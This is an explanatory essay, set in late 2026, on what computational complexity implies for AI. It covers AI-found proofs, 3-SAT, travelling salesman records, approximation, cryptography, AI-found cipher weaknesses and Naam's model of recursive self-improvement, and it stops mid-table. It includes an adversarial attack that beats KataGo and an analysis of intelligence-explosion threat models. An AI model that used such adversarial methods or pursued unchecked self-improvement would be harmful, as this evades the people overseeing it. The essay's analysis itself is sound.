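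Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives an example of how much weaker arithmetic circuits might be than logical circuits. Deciding whether a two-level logical circuit ever outputs "true" is NP-complete, but it is easy to decide whether an arithmetic circuit in VP computes anything other than zero, because one can try random numbers. If each variable is chosen at random from a million values, a polynomial of degree 100 that isn't identically zero has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of equaling zero.

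Translated directly to logical circuits, VP ≠ VNP becomes the statement that circuits of polynomial size and very limited depth cannot count the solutions to NP problems. Depth is the length of the longest chain of gates between an input and the output. VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply this statement about logical circuits. Proving it would be a major advance, but it would still be weaker than proving that NP-complete problems need large circuits.

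The result removes one way the belief in P ≠ NP could have been wrong. Roughly, small arithmetic circuits for the permanent would have given small logical circuits for NP-complete problems. That is a reason to become slightly more confident that P ≠ NP, as Aaronson did.

The proofs may matter more for their method than for what they prove. Anthropic's proof splits into two cases and finishes one by diagonalization. Aaronson expects the new arguments to avoid the natural proofs barrier, because diagonalization targets a specially constructed function, while natural proofs depend on a property that many functions share. He does not yet know how the arguments get around an algebraic version of relativization. Fortnow thinks they provide no technique for handling the full power of ordinary computation.

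### Matrix multiplication and hardness of approximation

On 24 November, OpenAI claimed to have settled how fast two n × n matrices can be multiplied. The school method takes about n³ operations, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes about n^2.81. In October, OpenAI announced an algorithm with an exponent of 2.25, and its new paper claims that no algorithm built from arithmetic operations can have a lower one. For matrices with 10,000 rows, an exponent of 2.25 would mean about a billion operations instead of the school method's trillion, ignoring constant factors. Root.cz reports that Lean versions of the main claims exist, though, as with VP ≠ VNP, they are not a substitute for independent human review.

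Proving a lower bound for matrix multiplication, like proving P ≠ NP, means showing that no better algorithm exists, although matrix multiplication is already in P. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected any lower bound above 2 on the exponent to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Many of his colleagues had been extremely confident that the exponent was exactly 2. If the proof of such a bound and the refutation of ETH are both correct, experts have recently been confidently wrong in both directions, since 3-SAT is easier than most people expected and matrix multiplication is harder. The 88 per cent in Gasarch's last poll should then carry less weight.

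An earlier AI contribution came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs and keep the best. In a 2025 preprint, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta used it on the problem of colouring the points of a network with four colours so that as many links as possible join points of different colours. They proved that getting within a factor of 0.987 of the best colouring is NP-hard, where the previous limit was 0.9883. AlphaEvolve found the gadget, a small network used as a building block in a reduction, and a brute-force program verified it. Mathematicians had already proved the rest of the argument. Results like this extend the family of problems that are hard if P ≠ NP, but they provide no evidence on whether P ≠ NP.

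### Could a smarter agent settle the question?

Fortnow and Aaronson have drawn opposite conclusions from the events of the same two months. Fortnow does not expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", and compares using language models on the problem to many cavemen working together to reach the moon. Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

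Fortnow, who knows the obstacles well, has been too cautious in his forecasts about AI. In June he could not get an AI system to produce a complete Lean proof that swapping the "yes" and "no" answers of a problem in P gives another problem in P, which is trivial to prove on paper. Five months later, AI systems produced Lean proofs of VP ≠ VNP. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow (2026) says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next, but he still thinks P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own.

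A commenter on his December post, Patrick, replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematics in months. He argued that anyone sure that AI will fail must also be sure that people would fail given hundreds of years. He cited the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres. Proving it also required ruling out infinitely many possibilities, and the eventual proof used techniques that did not exist when Kepler made the conjecture.

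This seems a good reason not to dismiss the possibility, but the successes are a selected sample. Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that OpenAI's October papers covered fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it had given its system, and he judged that none of the papers brought P versus NP closer. The companies have presumably tried P versus NP too, since it is now the best-known open problem in the field.

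Complexity theory can't predict how long the search for a proof will take. Finding a proof of limited length is an NP problem, but worst-case theorems apply to whole families of instances, and finding a proof of P ≠ NP is a single instance. A proof might be short and use an idea that nobody has had, or it might be too long for any computer to find. The standard axioms of mathematics may also not settle the question, in which case no agent, however intelligent, could prove an answer from them.

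Public projects have not yet produced a proof. Reservoir's *P vs NP* (2026), a page in a directory of Lean software, describes one effort as a framework for formalising a possible route to P ≠ NP. In late November, rumours spread that AI models had made mathematical discoveries too dangerous to publish, as Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. Aaronson is almost certain that AI companies have unpublished results that threaten encryption, but is much less sure what they are. Such results need not involve P = NP, because breaking most widely used ciphers requires solving problems that nobody has shown to be NP-complete.

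### What a proof would change

Fortnow would welcome a proof of P = NP that came with an efficient algorithm, because he thinks better optimisation would help cure diseases and would be worth losing current encryption. Gasarch doubts that civilisation would get through the transition in good shape. The benefits may also be shrinking. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems, and researchers joked that a proof of P = NP would win all seven prizes because the algorithm could find the other six proofs. AI systems now find proofs without such an algorithm, and Fortnow asks what else P = NP would offer, apart from breaking codes, that other methods can't.

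A proof of P ≠ NP would confirm the central assumption of Pebblebed's argument, but it would have little immediate practical effect. It would not make any existing cipher provably secure or rule out an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time is only barely superpolynomial. The proof technique could matter more than the theorem if it also showed, for example, that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(n^0.9) steps. That would limit the size at which every formula can be solved in practice. Ignoring constant factors, no algorithm could then solve every formula with 1,000 variables in fewer than about 10¹⁵⁰ steps.

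## Typical cases, approximate answers and problems built to be hard

Even a proof that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(n^0.9) steps would only guarantee that hard formulas exist. It wouldn't show that they are common, or that finding a nearly perfect answer is hard. It wouldn't be enough for cryptography either, because cryptography needs problems that are hard almost every time.

### Who chooses the instances

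Quicksort, a widely used method of sorting a list, has a slow worst case that rarely matters. It picks one item, separates the others into smaller and larger ones, and sorts each group the same way. For a million items in random order, it makes about 25 million comparisons on average. If it picked the smallest remaining item every time, it would make about 500 billion. That practically never happens by chance, but *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that an attacker who chooses the input can force the worst case and overload a server.

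A problem's average difficulty depends on the probability distribution over its instances, and some NP-complete problems are easy on average under a natural distribution. One example is finding a Hamiltonian path, a route along the links of a network that visits every point exactly once. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each pair of points is linked. In 1987, Yuri Gurevich and Saharon Shelah described an algorithm that finds a Hamiltonian path in such a network, or shows that none exists, in average time proportional to the number of points.

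If "fast on average" just means having a short average running time, the same algorithm can be fast on one type of computer and slow on another. Suppose one instance in 2^n takes 2^n steps, which adds only one step to the average. A slower type of computer might square every running time, so that this instance takes 4^n steps and adds 2^n to the average. In the 1980s, Leonid Levin avoided this problem by averaging a small fixed power of the running time instead.

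Instances that arise in practice follow no known distribution, so we can learn little about them from theorems about averages. Many have regularities that a program can exploit. Clause-learning solvers, for example, handle hardware-design formulas with millions of variables. But regularity doesn't guarantee that an instance is easy. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi proved in 1992 that if instances with short descriptions are the most likely, every algorithm's average running time is as bad as its worst case, up to a constant factor. This is because "the slowest instance of size n for this algorithm" is itself a short description, which makes that instance one of the more likely ones.

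### Random 3-SAT

To generate a formula with n variables and m clauses from the most studied distribution for 3-SAT, we pick three different variables at random for each clause and negate each of them with probability ½. The ratio of clauses to variables largely determines how hard the formula is to solve.

A random clause rules out one in eight assignments, so a given assignment satisfies all m clauses with probability (7/8)^m. With n variables, the average number of solutions is therefore 2^n × (7/8)^m. The average falls below 1 when there are more than about 5.19 clauses per variable, and almost all large formulas are then unsatisfiable.

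The change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable comes earlier than this. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) puts it at about 4.267 clauses per variable, where a random formula is equally likely to be satisfiable or not. The average number of solutions is misleading because a few formulas have a huge number. With 100 variables and 427 clauses, the average is about 220,000, although many formulas have none.

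The figure of 4.267 comes from a calculation in statistical physics. Jian Ding, Allan Sly and Nike Sun proved in 2015 that the same kind of calculation gives the correct threshold when clauses are long enough, but their proof does not cover clauses of three literals. Earlier proofs put the threshold for three-literal clauses between 3.52 and 4.49.

Formulas are hardest to solve near the threshold, where a search can go deep into a branch before finding that it contains no solution. A formula with far fewer clauses has so many solutions that a search soon finds one. When there are far more clauses, any wrong choice quickly leads to a contradiction, so the search can abandon each branch early.

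Survey propagation, a method physicists developed in the early 2000s, can solve formulas with a million variables below the threshold, at a ratio of about 4.2. Above the threshold, formulas are easier only by comparison with those at the peak. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that, at any fixed ratio well above the threshold, showing that a typical formula is unsatisfiable takes exponentially many steps of the kind of reasoning that clause-learning solvers use. At higher ratios the exponent is smaller, but the number of steps still grows exponentially.

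Random 3-SAT is a useful test of AI models because the difficulty is adjustable and every formula is new. In April 2025, *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* reported that the accuracy of leading language models dropped markedly near the threshold. DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, showed more signs than the others of having learned a search procedure. Newer models have since overtaken all of those tested.

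Even a much better model would eventually reach a limit if it worked only in words. Suppose it writes 100,000 words of reasoning and needs ten words to try one assignment. It can try 10,000 assignments, enough for exhaustive search on 13 variables, and must rely on shortcuts beyond that. A model that can run programs has no such limit. It can pass the formula to a SAT solver, or write one, as GPT-5.6 Sol did for 189 families of formulas. The test therefore measures how well a model can search by writing, which may be very different from how well it can solve large formulas with ordinary software.

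### Travelling salesman records

To solve a travelling salesman problem exactly, a program has to find a tour and prove that no shorter one exists. The usual proof starts with a linear program that gives each link between two cities a weight from 0 to 1, requires the weights at every city to add up to 2, and minimizes the sum of each link's length times its weight. Any tour meets these conditions if the links it uses have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, so the minimum can't be greater than the length of the shortest tour.

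This first lower bound can be far below the length of the shortest tour. Suppose six cities form two triangles with sides of 1 kilometre, and the triangles are 10 kilometres apart. The weights that minimise the total length produce two separate loops totalling 6 kilometres, which isn't a tour. Any tour must cross between the triangles at least twice, so we can add the condition that the weights of the crossing links total at least 2. The bound then rises to 24 kilometres. Programs such as Concorde add many such conditions, and split the problem into cases when they run out of useful conditions to add.

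According to the encyclopedia article *Travelling salesman problem*, such methods had solved instances with up to 2,392 cities by the 1980s. In 2006, a team using the Concorde solver solved an instance with 85,900 locations on a computer chip. The number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits, but proving that the tour was the shortest took only about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. In 2025, William Cook, Keld Helsgaun and colleagues found the shortest walking route around 81,998 bars in South Korea.

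Much larger instances have known solutions that are nearly optimal. The World TSP has 1,904,711 cities, which University of Waterloo's *World TSP* describes as all the places registered as populated in two geographical databases, plus several research bases in Antarctica. *Solving TSPs* lists the best tour, from March 2018, as 7,515,772,107 metres long and the best lower bound as 7,512,218,268 metres. The tour is therefore at most about 3,600 kilometres, or 0.0473 per cent, longer than the optimum. The often quoted figure of 0.0474 per cent fits a slightly longer tour from 2011.

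Improvements have become very small. The University of Waterloo reports that by December 2003 Helsgaun had a tour at most 0.076 per cent longer than the shortest possible. Work over the next fourteen years shortened it by less than 0.008 per cent. Nearly three quarters of the improvement in that guarantee came from a better lower bound on the shortest possible length, which did not shorten the tour itself. For a catalogue of 2,079,471 stars, Cook, Helsgaun and colleagues have a tour at most 0.00074 per cent longer than the shortest possible.

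The number of cities does not reliably predict how hard an instance is to solve. University of Waterloo's *PJH17845* describes a chip-design instance from April 2002 that it still lists as open, though it has only 17,845 cities, about a fifth as many as the one solved in 2006. The best known tour is 48,092 units long, and the best lower bound is 48,083. The first recorded tour, from June 2002, took two and a half days of computing and was only 8 units longer than the current best. One likely reason for the difficulty is that distances on a chip often repeat, so a huge number of tours have almost the same length.

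These results are consistent with the problem's NP-hardness, which allows easy instances of any size. They show that worst-case hardness may make no noticeable difference to a delivery firm or a chip designer. A superintelligence could shorten the World TSP tour by at most 0.05 per cent.

### What approximation can guarantee

The travelling salesman programs have no guarantee of doing as well on the next instance. An approximation algorithm guarantees that its answer to every instance is within a stated factor of the best one. The best achievable factor varies greatly between NP-hard problems.

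For 3-SAT, we can ask for an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. If every clause has exactly three different variables, random values satisfy each clause with probability 7/8, so they satisfy 7/8 of the clauses on average. Some assignment must do at least as well as the average, so any formula with fewer than eight such clauses has a solution, because failing one clause would leave at most 6/7 of them satisfied, which is below 7/8.

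An algorithm can find an assignment at least this good without relying on luck. It sets the variables one by one, each time choosing the value that gives the higher expected number of satisfied clauses if the remaining variables are set at random. Suppose x appears in two clauses and ¬x in a third. Setting x to true satisfies two clauses and leaves the third with a ¾ chance of being satisfied, for an expected total of 2.75. Setting it to false gives 1 + 2 × ¾ = 2.5. The expected number before x is set is the average of these two, 2.625 (7/8 of three), so the better choice never lowers it.

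If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can give a better guarantee than this simple method. In the late 1990s, Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee any larger fraction, such as 87.6 per cent, even for formulas in which some assignment satisfies every clause. His reduction turns satisfiable formulas into satisfiable ones, and unsatisfiable formulas into ones in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 7/8 + ε of the clauses, for any ε > 0, however small. An algorithm that guaranteed 87.6 per cent on satisfiable formulas could distinguish the two kinds, and so decide 3-SAT.

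The reduction uses certificates written so that a checker can test one by reading only three bits, which it selects at random according to certain rules. A correct certificate passes every test. If no correct certificate exists, any string written in its place fails nearly one test in eight. Each possible test becomes a clause, and the bits of the certificate become the variables.

Other problems allow much better guarantees. Suppose we want to fill a bag with the most valuable load we can choose from 100 items. The most valuable item is worth a million and fits in the bag by itself, so the best load is worth at least a million. We round every value down to a multiple of 100, which loses less than 100 per item, or 10,000 in total. That is at most 1 per cent of the best load. After we divide by 100, the values are whole numbers up to 10,000, and a standard method finds the best load for these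 rounded values by filling in a table of about 100 million entries. Finer rounding gives any accuracy we want, and halving the maximum error only doubles the work.

The travelling salesman problem covers nearly the whole range of approximability, depending on which distances are allowed. If they can be any numbers, no fast algorithm can guarantee a tour within a fixed factor of the shortest unless P = NP. Suppose that, in the reduction from the Hamiltonian circuit problem, we put unlinked cities a million times n apart instead of 2. A tour that uses even one missing link is then over a million times as long as a Hamiltonian circuit, so a fast algorithm that guaranteed to stay within a factor of a million would reveal whether a circuit exists. If a detour is never shorter than the direct route, Christofides and Serdyukov's method from the 1970s produces a tour at most 50 per cent longer than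 the shortest. *Travelling salesman problem* reports that nobody beat this guarantee for all such distances until 2020, and then only by a tiny amount.

| Problem | Guarantee in polynomial time | NP-hard to guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Most valuable load | Within any chosen percentage | The exact optimum |
| Shortest tour of points in a plane | Within any chosen percentage | The exact optimum |
| Shortest tour, if detours never help | Very slightly under 50 per cent too long | Within 0.8 per cent |
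| Most clauses, three variables each | 7/8 of the clauses | Any larger fraction |
| Largest fully linked set in a network of n points | Hardly better than a single point | Within a factor of n^0.99 |

The last column, like other hardness results, concerns worst cases. On maps, travelling salesman programs routinely find tours within a small fraction of a per cent of the shortest length, while the general guarantee is just under 50 per cent. When a nearly optimal answer is almost as valuable as the best one, we can infer little from NP-hardness about how useful an AI system could be.

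### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes an argument by the technology writer Ramez Naam that gives important cases of protein folding as an example of an exponentially difficult problem. AI systems have since become very good at predicting protein shapes, so the example is a useful test of what such hardness results mean.

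The best-known results concern a simplified model that treats a protein as a string of beads on a grid. Consecutive beads sit at neighbouring grid points, and no two beads share a point. Each bead is either H, for hydrophobic (water-avoiding), or P, for polar. A fold scores one point for every pair of H beads that are next to each other on the grid but not on the string. The string HPPH scores 0 when it is straight and 1 when it bends into a square, because the bend puts its two H beads next to each other.

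In 1998, Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the highest-scoring fold on a cubic grid is NP-hard, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a flat grid. The proofs construct chains whose best fold encodes the answer to another NP-complete problem, which for Berger and Leighton was a version of packing objects into bins. But an earlier algorithm by William Hart and Sorin Istrail guarantees at least three eighths of the best score on the cubic grid.

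Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the positions of a folded protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that had been determined by experiment. AlphaFold also compares the sequence with related ones from other species, because two positions that tend to change together during evolution are probably in contact. In a blind test in 2020, the second version's typical error along the protein's backbone was about the width of an atom.

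AlphaFold predicts the shape that a real protein takes. It doesn't solve the NP-hard problem of finding the lowest-energy shape, because it neither searches for that shape nor proves that its prediction has the lowest energy. Its training examples were mostly natural proteins, which tend to fold reliably, and it is less accurate on proteins with few known relatives. There is no reason to expect it to find the lowest-energy fold for a chain built to encode a packing problem.

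The hardness proofs were therefore weak evidence that a machine couldn't predict protein structures. But AlphaFold doesn't show that intelligence can replace experiments, because it learned from data that laboratories took decades to collect. Other problems in chemistry also remain hard. Ordinary computers still can't simulate large quantum systems exactly, so chemists use approximations.

### Chess and Go

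Chess and Go on arbitrarily large boards are hard in a stronger sense than 3-SAT, because they provably take exponential time, without assuming P ≠ NP or any other conjecture. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved this for deciding which side can force a win in a version of chess with more pieces on an n × n board. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go, under Japanese-style rules, in 1983. The proofs use reductions to turn problems that need exponential time, as shown by diagonalization, into positions on a large board.

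However, both theorems describe how the work grows with the size of the board, and a standard chessboard always has 64 squares. A board of fixed size has a finite number of positions, roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ for chess and 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ for Go, so a table could in principle list the best move in each. Such a table is far too large to build, but this follows from the number of positions, not from the theorems.

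A program also does not need to play perfectly to win, only to make less serious mistakes than its opponent. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 and AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players in 2016, though neither could play perfectly. Nathan Myhrvold, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers. *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that chess and Go are difficult in exactly this way, and computers have mastered them anyway. This is a good objection to treating a hardness theorem as a limit on performance against people, but the theorems hold however well a program plays.

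A program can also play ordinary positions at a superhuman level and still make serious errors on unusual ones. In 2022, researchers at FAR AI, MIT and elsewhere trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. Their program played badly by normal standards, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo by steering it into positions it misjudged, in which one group of stones encircles another. A human amateur could learn the method and win with it. Like Quicksort, KataGo did well on average but had bad cases that an opponent could look for.

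### Why ciphers need more than P ≠ NP

In cryptography, the defender tries to make instances hard. An approximate answer doesn't help the attacker, since a key with 127 of its 128 bits right normally decrypts nothing. The defender needs more than worst-case hardness, because a good cipher has to resist attack for nearly every key that a user might pick at random. If P ≠ NP, some instances of 3-SAT are hard, but a cipher based on 3-SAT might still be easy to break for all but one key in a trillion.

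A cipher based on an NP-complete problem can still be easy to break. In 1978, Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher based on the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete. To make decryption possible, they started with an easy list of numbers, in which each was larger than the sum of all the earlier ones, and then disguised the list with multiplication. Adi Shamir found a polynomial-time attack a few years later. It worked because the disguised lists were an easier special case of subset sum, so it didn't solve the problem in general.

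The defender also needs to know the answer to the hard instance, and building the instance around a known answer can make it easy to solve. Suppose we choose a secret assignment and build a 3-SAT formula from random clauses that it satisfies. The assignment can make a clause's three literals true or false in seven ways, since it can't make all three false. Each literal is true in four of the seven. If a variable appears in 1,000 clauses, about 571 of them will contain the literal that matches its secret value. An attacker can find that value by counting which of the variable's two literals appears more often.

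Cryptographers need one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on random inputs. Multiplying two large primes is the standard example, because nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor the product. Public-key encryption needs more than a one-way function, because it must let anyone encrypt a message with a published key while letting only the holder of the matching private key decrypt it. Websites use it, or closely related methods, to agree on a secret with first-time visitors.

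For some problems, cryptographers can prove that random instances are as hard as the worst ones. The discrete logarithm problem is to find x, given a number g, a prime p and the remainder of g^x after division by p. Suppose someone had a method that worked for one value of x in a hundred. Given a difficult g^x, they could multiply it by g^r for a random r and try the method on the result, g^(x+r). After about a hundred attempts, each with a new r, the method would probably work, and subtracting r would give x. So either nearly all values of x are hard to find or none are. The argument doesn't show which, and nobody has proved that the discrete logarithm problem is NP-complete.

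In 1996, Miklós Ajtai found a similar link for lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. He proved that solving certain random lattice problems is at least as hard as approximately solving another lattice problem in the worst case. But the approximation is loose enough that the second problem is probably not NP-hard, so his theorem doesn't base cryptography on P ≠ NP either.

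### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Russell Impagliazzo, who later co-proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), described the possibilities in 1995 as five worlds. All are consistent with what mathematicians had proved at the time:

| World | NP problems in the worst case | Random instances | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Easy | Easy | Almost none |
| Heuristica | Hard | Easy | Almost none |
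| Pessiland | Hard | Hard, but nobody can make them with known answers | Almost none |
| Minicrypt | Hard | Hard, and one-way functions exist | Secret-key ciphers and digital signatures |
| Cryptomania | Hard | Hard, and one-way functions exist | Public-key encryption as well |

He illustrated them with a schoolteacher who wants to embarrass the young Carl Friedrich Gauss by setting a problem Gauss can't solve and then showing the class the answer. In Algorithmica, Gauss can solve anything whose answer the teacher can check. In Heuristica, hard problems exist, but finding one takes the teacher about as long as Gauss needs to solve it. In Pessiland, the teacher can easily set hard problems but can't solve them either. Minicrypt is the first of these worlds where he can set a hard problem and know the answer. In Cryptomania, he can also agree on a secret with another pupil by talking in front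 of Gauss, who still can't work it out.

A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out Algorithmica, at least in its strict form, but leave the other four worlds possible. Basu and Sabin quote Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at NIST, the US standards institute, who points out that even if P = NP, ciphers that are breakable in theory might remain secure in practice.

Most cryptographers act as though we live in Cryptomania, but the evidence is mainly that people have tried to break public-key systems and failed. Pimpale (2026) argued in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption depends on shaky mathematical assumptions and that AI systems might break it. If they broke every possible public-key method but left one-way functions intact, we would be living in Minicrypt. Two people who had met beforehand and shared a key could still encrypt their messages, but websites would need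 some other way to share keys with new visitors.

### What the discoveries of autumn 2026 mean for encryption

The refutation of ETH doesn't determine which of the five worlds is ours, because the new algorithms are still superpolynomial. The known algorithms don't give an attacker a practical tool either. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* suggests that the result could threaten widely used encryption in future, but the algorithms would have to improve enormously first. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as a form of "raw research data".

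Suppose that a formula describing a cipher with a 128-bit key has 10,000 variables. Even if the constant in OpenAI's exponent were only 1, the algorithm would take about 2^3,295 steps, whereas trying every key takes 2^128. Most of the variables only record intermediate steps of the encryption, and their values follow once the key is known, so an attack that treats them all as unknown is extremely wasteful.

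If the refutation is correct, it does rule out one theoretical ideal, a family of ciphers in which encryption takes a number of logic gates proportional to the key's length, but finding the key takes exponentially many steps as keys get longer. The formula that describes such a cipher grows only in proportion to the key, so the new algorithms find the key in subexponential time.

The best published method for factoring has been subexponential for decades, and cryptographers have responded by using longer keys. NIST estimates that breaking the RSA cipher, which relies on factoring being hard, takes about 2⁸⁰ steps with a 1,024-bit key and 2¹¹² with a 2,048-bit key. If the attack were exponential in the length of the key, doubling the length would have raised 2⁸⁰ to 2¹⁶⁰.

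A more direct challenge to encryption came on November 30, when Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, the basis of two post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These are designed to resist quantum computers, which could break RSA with Shor's algorithm. Unreleased versions of Claude had found the results. According to Anthropic's summary, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), one paper gives a quantum algorithm that solves some of the underlying problems asymptotically faster than earlier methods. It is faster only for keys much larger than anyone uses, and dramatically slower at real key sizes. Anthropic still considers the two standards among the strongest available, although the result lowered its long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, the more regular kind used in both standards. The other three papers raised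 its confidence in unstructured lattices.

Two days later, the US government issued a separate warning after AI companies disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use, Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. The NSA and two other government bodies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". A US official said the warning did not concern Anthropic's lattice papers, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

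Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have always existed, but do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They have not published their methods or named the affected systems. Because the recommended fix is to replace older public-key methods, the weaknesses probably involve factoring or discrete logarithms, but the companies have not confirmed this.

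*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting messages in which cryptocurrency prices fell sharply and even security experts struggled to judge the threat. So little has been published that outsiders can't tell whether the discoveries would let anyone break a real key. The discoveries don't imply that P = NP, and a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't have prevented them.

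New encryption also can't protect messages that somebody has already copied. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that intelligence agencies collect encrypted data they can't yet read, hoping to decrypt it later. If a message has to stay secret for twenty years, a weakness in its encryption matters even if nobody can exploit it for the first ten.

### Getting around the mathematics

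An attacker rarely needs to break a cipher. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists methods that leaked documents attribute to the NSA, including intercepting computers in the post to install bugs, tapping the fibre-optic links between data centres, and using legal orders to obtain private keys. It concludes that the exact difficulty of factoring is often among the least important considerations in a system's security.

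Software can leak keys even if the cipher is sound. Heartbleed, a flaw that became public in 2014, was in a program that many websites used for encryption. A visitor could send the server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and ask for it back. The server didn't check the length, so it returned the message followed by up to 64 kilobytes of whatever was next in its memory, which sometimes included the private key.

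Careless key generation can turn a hard problem into an easy one. Factoring a product of two large random primes is slow, but Euclid's algorithm quickly finds a factor that two products share. For example, 77 and 91 share the factor 7, so 77 = 7 × 11 and 91 = 7 × 13. In 2012, Nadia Heninger and colleagues scanned the internet for RSA keys and found that many devices had picked their primes with poor random number generators, so some keys shared a prime. They could work out the private keys of about one in 200 of the web servers and other devices using the standard encryption for websites.

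AI systems can look for flaws like these without any breakthrough in complexity theory. They can also exploit people. In July 2020, a small group of attackers took over the Twitter accounts of Joe Biden, Apple and others without breaking any encryption. They phoned Twitter employees, pretended to be from the company's IT department, and persuaded some to enter their login details on a fake website.

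## The argument that computational complexity rules out an intelligence explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design an even better machine, which could do the same. He called this an intelligence explosion. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge added that each machine might design its successor faster than it had itself been designed.

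According to the complexity argument, there will be no intelligence explosion if the difficulty of designing a better AI grows faster than the designer's ability, because each step will gain less than the one before or take longer. This version of the argument doesn't depend on P ≠ NP, and it allows for machines much cleverer than people.

### Why designing a better AI might be a hard search problem

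Some of the tasks involved in improving an AI are certainly NP-hard. One is laying out a chip so that the wires between its components are as short as possible. Another is deciding which values a program should keep in a processor's few fastest memory slots. Two values in use at the same time can't share a slot, so this is the problem of colouring a network, with values as points and slots as colours. People have used such examples in posts on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, to argue that an AI trying to improve itself would soon get stuck.

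The examples make it unlikely that an AI could always find the best layout, but it only needs a better one. Chips improved enormously for decades while engineers relied on approximate methods. But if a chip's wires are 10 per cent longer than necessary, even a perfect layout can remove only that excess, so an AI couldn't keep improving for long this way.

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, another LessWrong post, makes the bolder conjecture that designing an entire artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle about as wide a range of problems as a person, takes time exponential in the length of its program. The post treats design as a search for a program that scores highly on some formula for intelligence. One reason it gives is an analogy with NP-completeness, since an AGI, like a solver for an NP-complete problem, would be a single tool that solves a huge range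 of problems. Another is that Solomonoff induction, an idealised way of learning that considers every program that could have produced the data, takes on the order of T × 2^T steps even if each program may run for only T steps.

Evolution produced human intelligence without exponential computing power, which is a problem for the conjecture. The post attributes this to luck. In a large enough universe, intelligence would evolve somewhere even if the odds were extremely low, and observers would exist only where it had. People trying to build intelligence couldn't expect the same luck, so they would have to copy the difficult part of the brain.

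A commenter replied that complexity theory describes how difficulty grows and is a bad analogy for reaching a fixed level of intelligence. The post's author accepted that human-level AI might be feasible even if the growth is exponential. The search also doesn't have to go through all programs. Developers train a neural network by repeatedly making small changes to its numbers that reduce its errors, and networks trained this way produced the proofs of autumn 2026 without anyone copying a brain. The conjecture gives little reason to expect progress to stop near the human level, though it could still be true of the best possible programs.

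### Naam's calculation

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Ramez Naam makes only the mild assumption that difficulty grows as the square of intelligence. He takes the square from chemistry, where the fastest approximate methods for modelling molecules need about N² steps. In a follow-up essay, he defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research, so a designer at level 2 does twice as much work in a given time as one at level 1.

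In the original version of his essay, which *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes, Naam said that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole human team that built it could design one only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Suppose that the team is at level 1 and that designing an AI of level N takes N² units of work. In one unit of time, a level-2 AI does two units of work, which is enough to design an AI of level √2, or about 1.41. That successor could design an AI of level 1.19, and later generations would fall back towards level 1.

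*Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that an AI could "design" an equally intelligent successor by copying itself. The calculation is also unfair because it gives the AI less time than the human team. Designing a level-2 AI takes four units of work, so the team must have spent four units of time on it, but the AI gets only one. With four units of time, the AI does eight units of work and reaches √8, or 2.83, which is 41 per cent above its own level. Naam's updated essay gives almost the same figure. His AI designs a successor that is 40 per cent more intelligent, the next improvement is 19 per cent, and the process levels off once intelligence has doubled overall.

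The AI's intelligence levels off at 4 because a level-4 AI does 16 units of work in four units of time, just enough to design another level-4 AI. Naam concludes that this isn't a takeoff. But a level-4 AI has four times the research ability of the entire team that built the first AI. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that Good's and Vinge's arguments don't require intelligence to grow forever, and that improvements matter if they end well above the human level.

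Even this limit depends on three further assumptions. Each round lasts the same time, the hardware never improves, and every design starts from nothing. The table shows what happens when one of the last two changes, with four units of time per round throughout:

| AI | Naam's revised model | Each design builds on the last | Hardware doubles every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
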